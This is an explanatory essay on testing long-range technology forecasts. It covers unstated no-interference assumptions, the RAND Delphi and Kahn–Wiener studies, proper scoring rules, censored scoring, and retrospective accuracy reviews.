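# Can long-range technology forecasts be tested, and how much depends on assuming that nothing interferes?

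## What does a long-range technology forecast claim, and what does it leave unsaid?

A technology forecast is an estimate of when a machine, material or technique will arrive, how well it will perform, or how fast people will adopt it. A long-range forecast is one that covers ten or more years ahead. Forecasting became an organised practice after the Second World War. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a survey of the field, traces it to a 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces and then to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began in the late 1940s by assisting the Air Force. Companies adopted the practice in the 1960s and 1970s. Today governments and firms use such forecasts to choose research programmes, plan products and prepare policy.

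Over ten or thirty years, much can happen that has little to do with the technology itself, such as wars, economic collapses and new laws. A forecaster can allow for such events, exclude them openly, or exclude them without saying so, and the published sentence often looks the same in all three cases.

### One forecast, three readings

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a RAND experiment in which 82 experts, on six panels, made forecasts up to fifty years ahead. The panel on scientific breakthroughs considered when it would become feasible to control hereditary defects by modifying genes. In the last round, each expert named the year by which this had an even chance of happening. The median answer was 2000, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1990 to 2010. In headline form, the forecast was a 50% chance of gene modification for hereditary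 defects by 2000.

The experts' 50% may be an unconditional forecast, a probability that already accounts for every possible interference, including the chance that a nuclear war destroys the laboratories or a depression ends their funding. Or they might have meant "50% by 2000, provided there is no major war", which is a conditional forecast, one that holds only under a named condition. Or they might have pictured the laboratories working undisturbed, estimated how long the work would take, and given that date. That forecast is also conditional, but nobody has written down the condition.

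The study's wording gives some support to more than one of these readings. In the second round, Gordon and Helmer asked for the probability of "actual implementation", which suggests the unconditional reading. By the last round they had reworded the item as "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)", which excluded public refusal but did not change how war and depression were treated. The questions they quote from this panel mention neither war nor depression.

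Some respondents allowed for outside resistance. A minority of the panel thought drugs that alter personality were fifty or more years away, partly because they expected a hostile public to cause delays. The minority who doubted the gene forecast gave only a technical reason, that treatment would have to take place in the embryo, which nobody could reach. A median over answers like these may well combine different readings of the question, with some respondents allowing for interference and others not. A separate panel in the same study gave median estimates of a 10% chance of another major war within ten years and a 25% chance within twenty-five. Those chances are not small, and a reader cannot tell whether the gene panel's dates allow for them.

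Stating a forecast's condition helps only if readers remember it. The oceanographer Roger Revelle gave an example in the mid-1960s, at a meeting whose proceedings appear in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). In 1935 a US planning commission predicted 165 million Americans by 1990. The man who organised the work said the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. "Everybody bought his prediction, paying no attention to the rider," Revelle said. By 1965 the country already had 190 million people.

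### Terms for judging a forecast

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between the date it is made and the date it is about. The gene forecast has a horizon of 36 years.

*Interference* is an event or decision outside the process being forecast that stops, delays or speeds up the technology. A moratorium on gene experiments would be interference, but a failed experiment would not, because failure is part of the process. Interference can also make a technology arrive earlier than forecast. H. G. Wells, in a 1914 novel that the social scientist Fred Iklé discusses in Daedalus, put atomic bombs in a war of the 1950s, but a wartime crash programme produced them in 1945. The *no-interference assumption* is the premise, stated or not, that no interference will stop or delay the technology before the forecast date.

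*Resolution criteria* are the written rules for judging a forecast true or false. For a forecast about gene modification, they would specify whether one patient in a trial is enough or whether doctors must be able to prescribe the treatment. This precision makes questions narrower. In a master class on forecasting tournaments, published by the online magazine Edge (2015), the speaker granted that tournament questions "have to be rigorously resolvable, which means they have to be micro", while the policy debates people care about are large.

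The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50%, like the gene panel's headline, scores 0.25 either way, so the outcome in 2000 alone could not show whether it was a good forecast.

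*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and measuring it requires a set of forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener are an example of poor calibration. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2017, interpreted them as 90–95% confident in a list of a hundred innovations for the year 2000, but later judges rated about 45% of the list accurate.

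Not everyone accepts accuracy as the test of a forecast. Iklé argued that a prediction meant to guide a decision succeeds if it leads to a better choice, whether or not anyone checks it afterwards. The National Academies take much the same view. But we can't know that a choice was better without knowing how the rejected option would have turned out, and Iklé concedes that this is often impossible. Someone who buys a Chrysler, for example, never learns how he would have fared with the Ford. Comparing forecasts with events is a narrower test, but it is one that people can carry out.

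### What each kind of forecast takes for granted

The simplest long-range forecasts predict an event by a certain date. In the 1960s Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that by 2000 housewives would probably have a robot maid. The sociologist Daniel Bell quotes him in Daedalus, with some amusement. Seaborg gave a date, a hedge and a description of the robot (box-shaped, with one large eye on top). The quoted passage doesn't describe any steps between 1967 and 2000, so a reader can't tell what would have to go right for the forecast to come true.

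Extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future. *The Futurists*, a *Time* essay of the same period, called it the basic tool of forecasting. The best-known example is Moore's law, which projects future improvement in computer processing from its historical rate. The method assumes that the past trend will continue, and the National Academies warn that it becomes less reliable when the forces behind the trend change.

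How much interference a trend already includes depends on the years the forecaster fits it to. A trend fitted to 1900–1966 covers two world wars and a depression, so it includes some average amount of disruption. One fitted to 1946–1966 includes much less, and extending it for three decades assumes that the calm will last.

Expert polls pool the judgement of specialists. Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and the reasons for dissent, and then revise their own answers. The organisers assume that everyone is answering the same question. Over three rounds, the middle half of the gene panel's answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010, but this may reflect agreement about biology only. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected" and has to work with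 what experts can extrapolate from the present.

A scenario is a story about one possible future. Scenario writers are usually the most open of all forecasters about their premises, but their forecasts are usually the hardest to score because they often don't include a probability. Readers may also mistake a handful of scenarios for the full range of what could happen.

### The "surprise-free" projection

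Kahn and Wiener stated the no-interference assumption early and unusually openly. They published *The Year 2000* in 1967 and set out its framework in Daedalus the same year. Their central device was a "surprise-free" projection, which extended long-run trends such as industrialisation, urbanisation and the spread of education. It left out the kinds of event that had dominated the century until then.

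For the established nations, the "surprise-free" projection explicitly excluded major changes caused by invasion and war, revolution, famine and pestilence, natural disaster, or depression. It also excluded some developments many people would have welcomed, such as a stronger United Nations and a China growing at 10% a year. "Surprise-free" is a broader condition than "no interference" because it excludes good luck as well as bad.

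Kahn and Wiener used theory and evidence to adjust current trends in their surprise-free projection, rather than simply extending them. As a result, it gave a world population of 6.4 billion for 2000, compared with about 7.2 billion in a naive projection.

They did not expect the condition to hold. They asked what a surprise-free projection might have looked like in 1900, then listed what the next 33 years had brought: the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the rise of communism, and the Great Depression. The following 33 years added another world war and nuclear weapons. They thought nobody forecasting in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of these events. The premise had failed in both periods, though two periods are a small sample. They wrote that 33 years without many political and technological surprises would itself be very surprising.

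They argued that over such horizons no single course of events stands out as likely, so an analyst who wants to examine any future in detail has to pick one almost arbitrarily. For a sceptical reader, the surprise-free version would serve chiefly as "a norm for comparison and disagreement". They built a "Standard World" as their least improbable future and added eight variations, none of which included a large central war. The variations stay close to the surprise-free future, and a reader who treated them as the full range of real possibilities would leave out the largest disruptions.

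The events they left out can become likely over a long horizon, even when the risk in any one year is small. The man introducing Kahn's *The Year 2000*, a recorded talk on the same study, credited him with warning that a risk of nuclear war of only 1 in 50 would add up to a 50% chance by 2000. That is about right if the 1 in 50 is a yearly risk, since 33 years at 2% a year give 49%. The 1 in 50 was an illustration, not Kahn's own estimate.

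Kahn and Wiener did not apply this caution to their list of a hundred innovations, the part of the work that people later found easiest to score. Earlier in the same essay, they introduced the list as areas where innovation "will almost certainly occur", with no condition about war or depression. Anyone who reads the list apart from the essay, as most would, sees a hundred forecasts without their premise.

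### Putting the interference back in

The relation between a conditional forecast and an unconditional one is simple arithmetic. Let X be the technology and T the date. Interference either occurs before T or it does not, so:

P(X by T) = P(X by T if no interference) × P(no interference) + P(X by T if interference) × P(interference)

Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 70% chance of arriving on time if nothing interferes. If there is an 80% chance that nothing interferes, and the technology would still have a 20% chance of arriving on time if something did, the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. A forecaster who publishes 70% and a critic who says 60% may therefore agree on all the engineering, because only the forecaster's figure assumes no interference.

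Interference that speeds up the work raises the overall probability instead. If the chance of arrival with interference were 90%, the overall probability would be 74%, and the published 70% would be too low.

The identity holds for any numbers, provided that someone has defined what counts as interference, including whether a mild recession or a change of minister does. A forecast with an unstated premise supplies only the first number, and the reader has to find or guess the others.

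Whether a forecast can be scored is a separate question from what we could learn from a miss. Suppose the 70% forecast has precise resolution criteria, a war breaks out in the fifth year, and the technology has not arrived by T. If the forecast was unconditional, it can be scored, and it gets a poor 0.49. If it was explicitly conditional on peace, it is not scored, because the condition failed. If the author never wrote down whether he was assuming peace, a critic will call the forecast a miss, the author will reply that he had assumed peace, and the text cannot settle the dispute. Even when the forecast can be scored, a single miss cannot show whether the author misjudged the engineering, misjudged the risk of war, or judged both well and was unlucky.

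## What makes a forecast dated decades ahead hard to score?

One miss is weak evidence about a forecaster, so judging long-range forecasts takes a large collection of old ones and a fair way to score them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such a collection because his employer, Open Philanthropy, relies on forecasts when it chooses grants, and he wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The best test would be an experiment comparing several forecasting methods on many questions, but the results would take at least a decade. So he searched for studies that had checked old forecasts, and paid the researchers behind one of them to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts alone. He found it "difficult to learn much of value" from any of this work, for seven reasons: vague wording, missing data, missing probabilities,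 no baseline, weak incentives, no way to identify causes, and doubtful relevance to the forecasts people make now.

### Wording that nobody can judge

Some old forecasts are easy to check. One from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, and one from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by the same year. Even here, a judge has to decide how close is close enough. If the count were 6.2 billion, the population forecast would be strictly wrong but would still have been useful to a planner.

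Other forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether this meant a universal vaccine, a single vaccine against several diseases, or wide delivery of several vaccines. Many countries had routine vaccination against several diseases by 2000, but nobody had a universal vaccine, so whether the forecast came true depends on the reading. Another forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so when it arrived depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions.

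These 1964 examples come from the RAND study by Gordon and Helmer, and some of the vagueness arose after the experts had answered. Muehlhauser quotes a forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" and asks what would count as one. That phrase comes from the narrative summary Gordon and Helmer wrote afterwards. The automation panel had considered a much more precise item, a machine that could answer a standard IQ test printed in English and score above 150.

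The prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use "between 1972 and 1988" is hard to score because those years show the spread of opinion on the panel, not a predicted period of arrival. Each expert gave a date by which they thought the chance was even, and the middle half of those dates fell between 1972 and 1988. A quarter of the experts didn't expect even odds until after 1988.

Gordon and Helmer conceded that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous. In several cases they had asked for the date of something that happens gradually. They thought that full precision would require legalistic wording, which would put respondents off.

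### Measurements that disappear

Scoring even a precise forecast requires a trustworthy measurement for its target date. One forecast from 1967 was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Muehlhauser's follow-up team found two sources for the true number, but their figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over. Another forecast, from 1980, was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The team found counts for other years but not for 2000, so they had to estimate the 2000 number from the trend.

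Naming a source in advance helps only if the source still exists when the forecast comes due. In Expert Political Judgment, a long study of expert predictions, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked whether particular states would deploy nuclear or biological weapons within ten or twenty-five years. The CIA's World Factbook was to settle the answers. The last forecasts come due in 2026, and the agency closed the Factbook in February of that year. The CIA's closing notice, *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell* (2026), gives no reason. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who posted the notice on his blog under the same title, found that the agency had also removed the archive of past editions. The Factbook was in the public domain, so anyone may keep a copy of an old edition. But whoever scores the forecasts will have to use another source for current information,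 and that source may define deployment differently.

### Why "it will happen" is not enough

Most of the forecasting exercises Muehlhauser found either gave no degree of confidence or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which people understand in very different ways. Without a stated probability, nobody can check a forecaster's calibration.

Suppose an author lists a hundred innovations and 45 arrive on time, roughly the rate that later judges found for Kahn and Wiener's list. The Brier score is 0.45 if the author gave each innovation a 90% chance, and 0.25 if the author gave each a 50% chance. If the author wrote "it will happen" and the judge takes this as 100%, the score is 0.55. When a forecast gives no probability, its score therefore depends on the one the judge chooses.

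On three of Gordon and Helmer's panels, experts named both the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening and the year by which they were 90% confident it would happen. The 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. An event with a 50% chance of happening by 1984, twenty years after the study, would therefore reach 90% in about 2000.

The summary left out most of the panel's uncertainty. The panel's median date for general immunization was 1994, so it gave only somewhat better than even odds of immunization by 2000, but the summary stated that it "will be available". If nearly half of such items failed to arrive by 2000, the panel would have been well calibrated, but a reader of the summary would think it had done badly. The summary included more of the uncertainty about population, forecasting 4.3 billion people by 1984 if there was no third world war and giving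 an 80–85% chance of avoiding one.

A stated probability is useful only if the forecaster means it, and some scoring methods give people a reason to exaggerate. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a *proper scoring rule* as one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score.

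The Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report has no effect on the last term. The term before it is zero only when q equals p, so she gets the lowest expected score by reporting honestly.

If the score is the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, forecasters no longer do best by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a score of 0.42. If she reports 100%, she expects a better score, 0.30, so she has an incentive to overstate her confidence.

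An improper scoring rule can also rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 products and had five hypothetical forecasters predict when each would fail. One forecaster had the most information and used it correctly, while another had the same information but expected failures too early. Two strictly proper rules ranked the correct forecaster first, but an improper rule, based only on the probability density each forecaster had placed at the actual failure time, ranked the one who was too early higher. Muehlhauser found that some forecasting studies had planned to check their results but had not used a proper rule.

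### What to compare a score with

Even a proper score means little on its own, because a forecaster can do well by choosing easy questions. Predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years takes no skill. Comparing the score with a baseline shows how hard the questions were. The baseline might be a poll of educated people taken when the experts made their forecasts, or a straight-line extension of the existing trend. Muehlhauser found that old long-range exercises rarely allow either comparison.

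Tetlock gave each question a complete set of answers that did not overlap, so that he could use random guessing as the baseline. For example, a country's borders could expand, contract or stay the same, so a random guess had a one in three chance of being right. "When will fusion power arrive?" has no such set of answers, and a judge who invents one afterwards can make the experts look good or bad.

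Whether a Brier score is good depends on the baseline it is compared with. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported a score of 0.217 for 743 predictions by Open Philanthropy staff. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is a reasonable baseline because about half of the predicted events happened. If only a tenth had happened, always answering 10% would have scored 0.09, and 0.217 would have been a poor result.

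The staff were fairly well calibrated, except at the highest confidence levels. They were weaker on *resolution*, which measures how well a set of probabilities separates the events that happen from those that don't. They scored 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Prieto reports that most of the predictions took seconds or minutes to produce. Only 13% had horizons of four or more years, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts made decades ahead.

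Forecasters also have more reason to be careful if they expect someone to check their work. Muehlhauser found that many long-range studies had no plan for scoring their forecasts, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent ones ever went back to do it. The studies were also rarely competitions, so there was seldom a way to compare two people or two methods on the same questions. Open Philanthropy did have a plan, but staff usually scored their own predictions, and 487 were overdue for scoring when Prieto counted.

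If one group of forecasters does better than another, the reason may be unclear. Gordon and Helmer's panels moved closer to agreement, perhaps because of feedback on the group's answers. But the organisers also reworded some questions between rounds, and some panel members left while others joined. Gordon and Helmer could only guess that the clearer wording had helped. Randomly assigning forecasters to different methods would separate the causes, but Muehlhauser found very few studies designed to do anything like this.

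Last, a good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Muehlhauser thinks Tetlock's studies come closest to meeting his standards, but their questions covered matters such as elections, economic growth and defence spending. Forecasters can answer these by starting from how often similar things have happened before, which they can't do for the first machine of its kind. Today's forecasters may also have read Tetlock's results, which his experts could not have done, and practised calibration, which his experts probably had not. The first difference makes forecasting harder and the second may make forecasters better, so the old scores may be too high or too low as a guide to present forecasts.

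### Scoring a forecast before its date

A forecast that something will happen by 2050 can be confirmed as soon as it happens, but it can't be shown false until 2050 has passed. Scoring only the settled forecasts therefore counts the early successes and misses the later failures. Some questions stay open even when the horizon is much shorter. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had a clear answer.

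A forecaster can give a judge more information by stating a distribution over dates, which assigns a probability to every possible deadline, such as 5% by 2030, 20% by 2040 and 50% by 2060. Medical researchers face a similar scoring problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. They know these patients survived until the end, but not how long they will live. Statisticians call such data *right-censored*.

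Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, deal with this by cutting off the forecast where the observations stop, then scoring what remains. In the logarithmic version, the score for an event that has not happened by today's date, c, is:

−ln(1 − F(c))

F(c) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by today. If the event hasn't happened, a forecaster who said 30% scores 0.36 and one who said 5% scores 0.05, where lower is better. If it has happened, the score depends on the probability density the forecaster put on the actual date.

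The *continuous ranked probability score* works on a similar principle. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline between the start of the forecast and today. Suppose two people made forecasts twenty years ago about the same technology. The cautious one added one percentage point for each year, reaching 20% by today. The optimistic one added three points a year, reaching 60%. Their scores, in years, would be:

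| Forecaster | Technology has not arrived | Technology arrived in year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (1 point a year) | 0.27 | 3.52 |
| Optimistic (3 points a year) | 2.40 | 2.15 |

Until a technology arrives, the more cautious forecaster has the better score, and someone who had said "never" would have a perfect score of zero. A long wait for a single technology is therefore little evidence of which forecaster has better judgement. Scores are more informative when they cover many technologies, including some that have arrived.

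These methods test only the part of a forecast that covers the past. Two people who gave the same probabilities for every deadline up to today get the same score, even if one expects the technology by 2040 and the other not before 2200. Jonkers and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Their proof also assumes that, given the known facts about each case, the date on which observation stops is unrelated to when the event happens. A fixed review date satisfies that assumption, but the assumption fails when a commentator looks up old forecasts because a breakthrough has just happened.

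Many forecasters give a single date instead of a distribution, and whether it can be scored early depends on whether it is a median or an average. Taggart and colleagues show that a judge can give a median a proper score before the event has happened. If someone's median was 2015 and the technology has still not arrived in 2026, the penalty is half the eleven-year gap, or 5.5. Medians of 2040 and 2060 both have a penalty of zero for now. An average date has no equivalent proper score, because the average depends on how late the latest possible arrivals might be, and nobody has observed those years yet. If some experts answer "never", as some of Gordon and Helmer's did, their answers also have no usable average, but a median can still be calculated as long as more than half of them name a year.

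Another approach is to score the same people on questions with nearer dates, but this assumes that skill at short-range forecasts carries over to long-range ones.

### Many forecasts, one history

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning. She lost, but *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) warns against judging an analysis by its result alone. Events with a 1% chance sometimes happen, and nobody can rerun the election to see how often Clinton would lose.

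Sam Wang, a co-founder of the consortium, blamed the state polls, which he said had been off in a way not seen in previous presidential elections. If one polling error affects many states, fifty state forecasts can all go wrong for the same reason, so they should not be counted as fifty separate tests of the method.

Long-range technology forecasts are hard to score because a single event can affect many of them. A war or depression between 1970 and 2000 could have delayed dozens of technologies that people expected by 2000. Researchers scoring those forecasts today can see only how they fared in the one history that took place.

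The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose a researcher scores 60 forecasts and finds that 35% came true. If the outcomes are independent, the standard error is:

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 60) = 0.062

That is about 6 percentage points, so a rough 95% range for the underlying success rate is 23% to 47%.

Now suppose that each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, because the same shocks affect many of them. The variance of the success rate grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of forecasts and ρ is the correlation. The 60 forecasts are then worth this many independent ones:

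60 / (1 + 59 × 0.1) = 8.7

With about nine effective forecasts, the standard error is 16 points and the rough 95% range runs from 3% to 67%.

A correlation of 0.1 is modest. If one forecast comes true, the chance that another does rises from 35% to 41.5%. If it fails, the other's chance falls to 31.5%. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true correlation will differ between collections of forecasts. At a correlation of 0.01, the 60 forecasts would be about as informative as 38 independent ones.

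Scoring more forecasts from the same period adds little information. At a correlation of 0.1, even 600 forecasts are less informative than ten independent ones, which limits what the large retrospective studies can show. Spreading the forecasts over different periods helps more. If the 60 forecasts came in groups of ten from six periods, and the correlation held only within each period, they would be as informative as about 32 independent ones.

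Even a sample equivalent to nine independent forecasts can be enough to detect a very bad record. If forecasters were 90% confident and only 35% of their forecasts came true, a correlation of 0.1 between the forecasts could not explain so large a gap. But the same sample would be too small to show whether a method with a 45% success rate was better than one with 35%.

### Which questions can people forecast?

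Muehlhauser could find no study that scored a large and varied set of long-range forecasts while avoiding the problems he listed, but he does not claim that long-range forecasting is impossible. Open Philanthropy decided to keep making such forecasts and learn from its own results. In 2022 Prieto reported that very few of Open Philanthropy's predictions concerned events decades away, so those results will take a long time to accumulate.

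One reply is that the question is too broad, because any average score depends partly on who chose the questions. Almost anyone can predict that the Sun will still exist in ten years, but nobody can predict how a coin will land on a particular day ten years from now. A test could make long-range forecasting look easy or impossible, depending on how many questions of each kind it included. Prieto found no clear link between time horizon and accuracy in forecasts at Open Philanthropy, and suggested that staff may have avoided long-range questions that looked too hard.

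Some kinds of question are easier to forecast than others. World population changes slowly, and most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. Control of a legislature can change at every election, and Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can beat chance two elections ahead. A new technology may depend on a steady trend, an unexpected discovery or a political decision, so two technology forecasts may differ greatly in difficulty.

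This reply is reasonable, but it becomes circular if people wait until they have seen the answers to decide which questions were predictable. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread on Muehlhauser's review suggested asking forecasters in advance how well they expect to do on a set of questions. The commenter also noted that we can already see whether people give confident answers to questions twenty years ahead or stay close to a baseline. We will have to wait the full twenty years to find out whether their 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten.

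## How accurate have technology forecasts of ten years or more been?

Despite these obstacles, several researchers have scored old technology forecasts. The share they judged correct ranges from 3% to 89%. Much of this spread comes from how the researchers chose the forecasts and what they counted as a success, though forecasters also differ in skill.

### Right by the date, or near the date?

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, assessed the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener had expected by 2000. Eight experts separately rated each one on a five-point scale. A 1 or 2 meant that a prediction had come true, with 1 for remarkable predictions and 2 for good ones. A 3 meant "not yet", and a 4 or 5 meant that the judge thought the forecast plainly wrong or baffling. As Muehlhauser explains, a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating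 was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

Under this rule, a single judge could make a forecast fail. If seven judges thought an innovation had arrived and gave it a 2, but the eighth gave it a 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. The judges also differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had arrived. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts direct to the home, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

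Muehlhauser's reading of Kahn and Wiener as 90–95% confident is open to dispute, because they wrote only that they "would probably agree" with that share of the estimates. He supports his reading with their second list, of 25 innovations they thought less likely. They described those as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which implies chances between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the hundred on the main list chances above 83%.

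Albright's judges did not penalise a forecast if the innovation arrived early. An innovation that Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000 could pass whether it came in 1975 or 1999. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, instead required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the forecast year. A forecast made in 1970 for 1990 has a 20-year horizon, so it would succeed only if the event happened between 1984 and 1996.

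Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that Fye and colleagues found a 14% success rate for forecasts of eleven years or more. They add that Fye and colleagues had excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so the 14% is weak evidence about forecasts as long as Kahn and Wiener's.

The follow-up that Open Philanthropy funded applied the same 30% rule to a larger set of long-range forecasts. A team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology did the work, which Mullins (2018) describes in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents dating from 1964 to 2000, and the team dropped one because it only cited other people's forecasts. The remaining 16 included the RAND study, *The Limits to Growth*, Kahn and Wiener's book, two NASA outlooks and several United Nations reports.

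The team extracted 769 forecasts and judged 761 of them specific enough to assess. They then looked for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, normally from two independent sources. They found it for 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35%) were successes. Success rates ranged from 18% for forecasts about the economy to 41% for forecasts about population. The rate for the 128 technology forecasts was 37%, close to the overall rate.

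The team left more than 300 of the assessable forecasts unjudged because it lacked time or evidence. The success rate would have been 20% if all of those had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but nobody knows whether the forecasts that were easy to check were also easy to get right.

The share of forecasts counted as right also depends heavily on the 30% rule. In the slightly smaller set that Mullins used for most of the analysis, 152 of 423 events (36%) happened inside the window, but 236 (56%) happened at some point. The rule is especially strict for forecasts that something will happen "by" a year, because the team treated that year as the predicted date. A 1967 forecast that a technology would arrive "by 2000" would be counted as wrong if the technology arrived in 1985.

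Mullins also concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but that calculation covers only the 236 events that happened. The other 187 have no arrival date, so the average leaves them out, even though many are technologies that are decades late. Counting only the 19 expert forecasts that came true, on average about six years sooner than predicted, makes the experts look too cautious, because another 39 had not come true. The average would also leave out any technology that a war or a law had stopped for good.

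### Did every method beat guessing?

Mullins's first key finding is that every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess. The success rate for a guess comes from a calculation, since nobody actually guessed. It supposes that a guesser picks a horizon of t years, between 1 and 36, and that the event is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. (The 59 years are the longest horizon in the sample plus the largest error that Mullins kept.) The window for success covers the target year and 30% of t on each side of it, so the guesser's chance of success is:

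(1 + 0.6t) / 59

For a 20-year horizon this is 13/59, or 22%. The average over all horizons from 1 to 36 years is 21%.

The test was then whether each method's results were bad enough to rule out a true success rate of at least 21%. None were, and Mullins concluded that all seven methods "generally perform better than a random guess". But the test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, so passing it is no evidence that a method was better. One of the methods that passed, a review of existing sources, had one success in eight forecasts, or 13%.

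Before running the test, Mullins removed twelve forecasts with errors of more than 23 years. All twelve were failures, so removing them favoured the forecasters, as Mullins acknowledges. The effect was small, raising the success rate for expert opinion from 16% to 17%. Nine of the twelve had failed because the event came too early, and in five of those cases it came before the forecast itself. One of these five, made in 1964, predicted an air-transport technology for 1984, but the team dated the technology to 1942. A forecaster is unlikely to have predicted something that already existed, so the team may have matched some of these forecasts to the wrong event.

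An appendix repeats the test with the outliers included and gives a p-value of 0.04 for expert opinion. By the appendix's explanation, a value that low is evidence that experts did worse than guessing, which contradicts the key finding. But the 0.04 doesn't follow from the numbers printed beside it. Nine successes in 61 forecasts, against a guess rate of 21%, give a p-value of 0.15. The p-value would be 0.04 if the guess rate were about 25%.

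A fairer guess rate for this study is 25%, which comes from averaging the same formula over horizons of 10 to 36 years. The 21% includes horizons of one to nine years, but every forecast in the sample had a horizon of at least ten. Longer forecasts are easier to get right by luck because the window for success widens with the horizon.

A direct test of Mullins's claim would start from the assumption that a method is no better than guessing, and then work out how often a guesser would do at least as well. With the outliers included, and using the counts in Mullins's main text, the results for the five methods with enough forecasts are:

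| Method | Successes | Success rate | Chance of doing as well by guessing at 21% | Chance of doing as well by guessing at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | under 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 0.85 | 0.96 |

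Trend analysis and models therefore beat guessing. Scenarios beat the lower guess rate but did not clearly beat the higher one. Expert opinion showed no sign of beating either. These figures are calculated as if the forecasts were independent, but many were about the same few decades, so the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table.

It is also hard to separate the accuracy of the methods from that of the documents the forecasts came from. Nearly all the quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents with very different results. NASA's *Outlook for Space* had a success rate of 68%, a United Nations study of urban and rural population 43%, and a United Nations study of agriculture 20%. The qualitative trend forecasts all came from one NASA document, and 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's RAND study. Mullins's finding that trend forecasts are more accurate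 than expert forecasts is therefore close to a finding that NASA and the United Nations did better than RAND's 1964 panels, which made forecasts on partly different subjects.

Mullins's sample may also include the RAND forecasts in a form that the experts would not have accepted. Mullins excludes any forecast with a probability between 40% and 60% because it does not commit to an outcome. But the examples he quotes, such as general immunization by 2000, match the RAND study's narrative summary, which left out the even chances that the panels had given. Applying the same rules to the panels' own answers would have excluded many of them.

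Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts were the most likely in their sample to come true eventually. They suggested that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The pattern did not hold in Mullins's sample, where only 33% of the expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 67% of those from quantitative trends.

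### Why computing stands out

Albright sorted the innovations that Kahn and Wiener forecast into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with 50% or less in every other field. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasting, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst were two about human hibernation, one about using nuclear explosives for work such as mining, and one about inexpensive missile defence.

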